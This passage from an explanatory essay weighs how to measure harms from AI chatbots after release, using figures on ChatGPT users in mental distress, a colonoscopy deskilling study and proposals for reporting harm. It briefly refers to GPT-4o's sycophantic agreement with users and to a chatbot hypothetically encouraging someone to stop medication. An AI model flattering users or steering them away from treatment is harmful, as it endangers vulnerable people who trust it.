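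| Sign | ChatGPT users in a given week | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | About 0.29% have schizophrenia, one cause of psychosis |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.4% of US adults made a suicide plan during 2023 |

According to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of the crises. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma and colleagues, 2019) estimated that 26.6 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 4,100 ChatGPT users would develop one every week even if the chatbot had no effect.

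The two columns of the table also measure different things. A weekly share depends on how long a crisis lasts. If each American adult who made a suicide plan during the year was in crisis for one week, about 0.03% of adults would be in such a crisis in any given week. If each crisis lasted five or six weeks, the share would be 0.15%, the same as among ChatGPT users. But some people never mention such plans to a chatbot, while others turn to one because they are in crisis. OpenAI's figure is therefore consistent with ChatGPT harming people, helping them or doing neither.

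False alarms are another problem, as OpenAI explains in a footnote. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a test that is right 99% of the time will correctly flag about 99 people in a million and wrongly flag about 10,000. The 0.07% could also include many false alarms. If the true share were 0.02% and the detector wrongly flagged another 0.05%, a new model that doubled the true share would raise the reported share only to 0.09%. OpenAI does not say how many of the people it counts are false alarms.

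To find out whether chatbots cause crises, researchers need to know how many similar people have a crisis without using a chatbot. A randomised trial would measure this, but by the formula used for the drug trials, it would need about 163,000 person-years to detect a doubled risk of psychosis. A trial that large would be hard for any university to run, and it would be difficult to persuade half the participants to avoid chatbots for a year.

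A developer could more easily compare two versions of its model by giving the new one to randomly chosen users and leaving a similar group on the old one. If 0.07% of users on the old version showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, a one-week test with about 4.7 million users, less than 1% of the total, could detect a 10% increase in that share. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o compared versions this way but measured approval instead of distress.

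A one-week comparison of a model's new and old versions would miss effects that take longer to appear. To detect those, the developer would have to keep some users on the old version for months. It would also need clinicians to check a sample of cases without knowing which version each person had used, because a friendlier model might simply encourage people to describe problems they already had. Comparing two versions also cannot show whether both cause harm, just as comparing rofecoxib with naproxen could not show how either compared with placebo.

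With patients' consent, researchers could link medical records to records of chatbot use and check whether people had used a chatbot more in the month before a crisis than in earlier months. But someone entering a manic episode sleeps less and may spend the night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use could be an early symptom of the crisis rather than its cause. The studies of heart attacks in the first week of painkiller use had the same problem.

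OpenAI has worked on how its models respond to people in distress. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, although two clinicians judging the same answer agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Better answers probably help users, but OpenAI did not measure whether users recovered. The FDA made a similar distinction in 1999 between ulcers seen through an endoscope and serious bleeding.

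### Loss of skill

People who rely on an AI system may also become worse at doing the same work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, polyps that can become cancerous. Some clinics now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Doctors used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

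| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to depend on the software and become less attentive without it. All the doctors were experienced, so beginners might be affected differently.

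Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London objected that the centres did far more examinations after the software arrived (1,382 compared with 795), so the fall might be due to tired or hurried doctors. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The last row of the table gives these doubts some support, because even with AI the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. The software may have made up for only part of a real loss of skill, but a heavier workload or healthier patients would also lower the detection rates both with and without AI.

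The study had no comparison group for the change over time. Researchers randomised which later examinations used AI, but not which doctors were exposed to it. They could settle much of the argument by following similar centres without AI over the same months. If detection fell there too, AI probably did not cause the decline.

Loss of skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies is easier to study than loneliness or psychosis among AI users. Clinics already record the result of every colonoscopy, so they know how many patients doctors examined and how many adenomas they found. A law firm or software company usually has no such record, so it would have to test its staff regularly without AI to find out whether they were losing skills.

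### Reporting harm after release

Several researchers want AI companies and regulators to collect reports of harm, as drug regulators do. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose two tiers. Companies would have to report severe events that fit a narrow definition, and anyone could report lesser problems. The researchers keep the definition narrow because vague or very broad rules could discourage companies from taking part or give regulators too many poor reports. They expect the system to be useful for rare, severe failures that tests before release miss.

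Such a system would probably have worked well for the strangest GPT-4o conversations. It would have worked badly for rofecoxib, because the drug's harm, though severe, looked like ordinary heart disease, and voluntary reports did not produce a clear signal until after the drug was withdrawn. Suicides among chatbot users would raise the same problem. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A 5% increase caused by chatbots would add 3,600 deaths a year, and a regulator could not detect it by counting reports.

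If a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking medication, the record of the conversation will show it, whereas a heart attack does not show whether a drug caused it. A regulator could act on a few such conversations without estimating how often they happen. The record is less useful if each conversation was harmless but hundreds of them gradually replaced time with friends. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares slow harms like this to those of industrial chemicals that build up in the body, and argues that nobody will be able to identify the individual victims.

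Dai and colleagues propose collecting reports about one AI system at a time and acting on patterns, as in the US vaccine reporting system, where officials investigate if an illness appears more often than its expected background rate. They note that the GPT-4o problem came to light on social media because it was serious, widespread and likely to go viral, and that subtler problems might not be noticed. A dedicated system would help with these, but only if users realised that something was wrong. People who enjoy being agreed with have little reason to complain, whereas a patient having a heart attack knows that he is ill, even if he doesn't suspect his painkiller.

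Reports could still be useful for comparing versions of a model. Developers know when they release an update and how many people use it, so they can compare complaints per million users before and after. But news coverage would distort the comparison, as it did when reports about rofecoxib surged after its withdrawal.

To detect common harms, regulators would need information about all users, including those who never complain. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) want governments to require companies to share data on who uses AI systems, how they use them and what harm follows, and to give approved researchers access. The Kaiser study of rofecoxib was possible because one health plan held records of both prescriptions and heart attacks. For chatbots, developers hold the usage records and hospitals hold the medical records, so researchers would have to combine them. Many users would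 object, since their conversations can be far more private than a list of prescriptions. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom, and suggest that companies share samples voluntarily or use methods that protect users' privacy.
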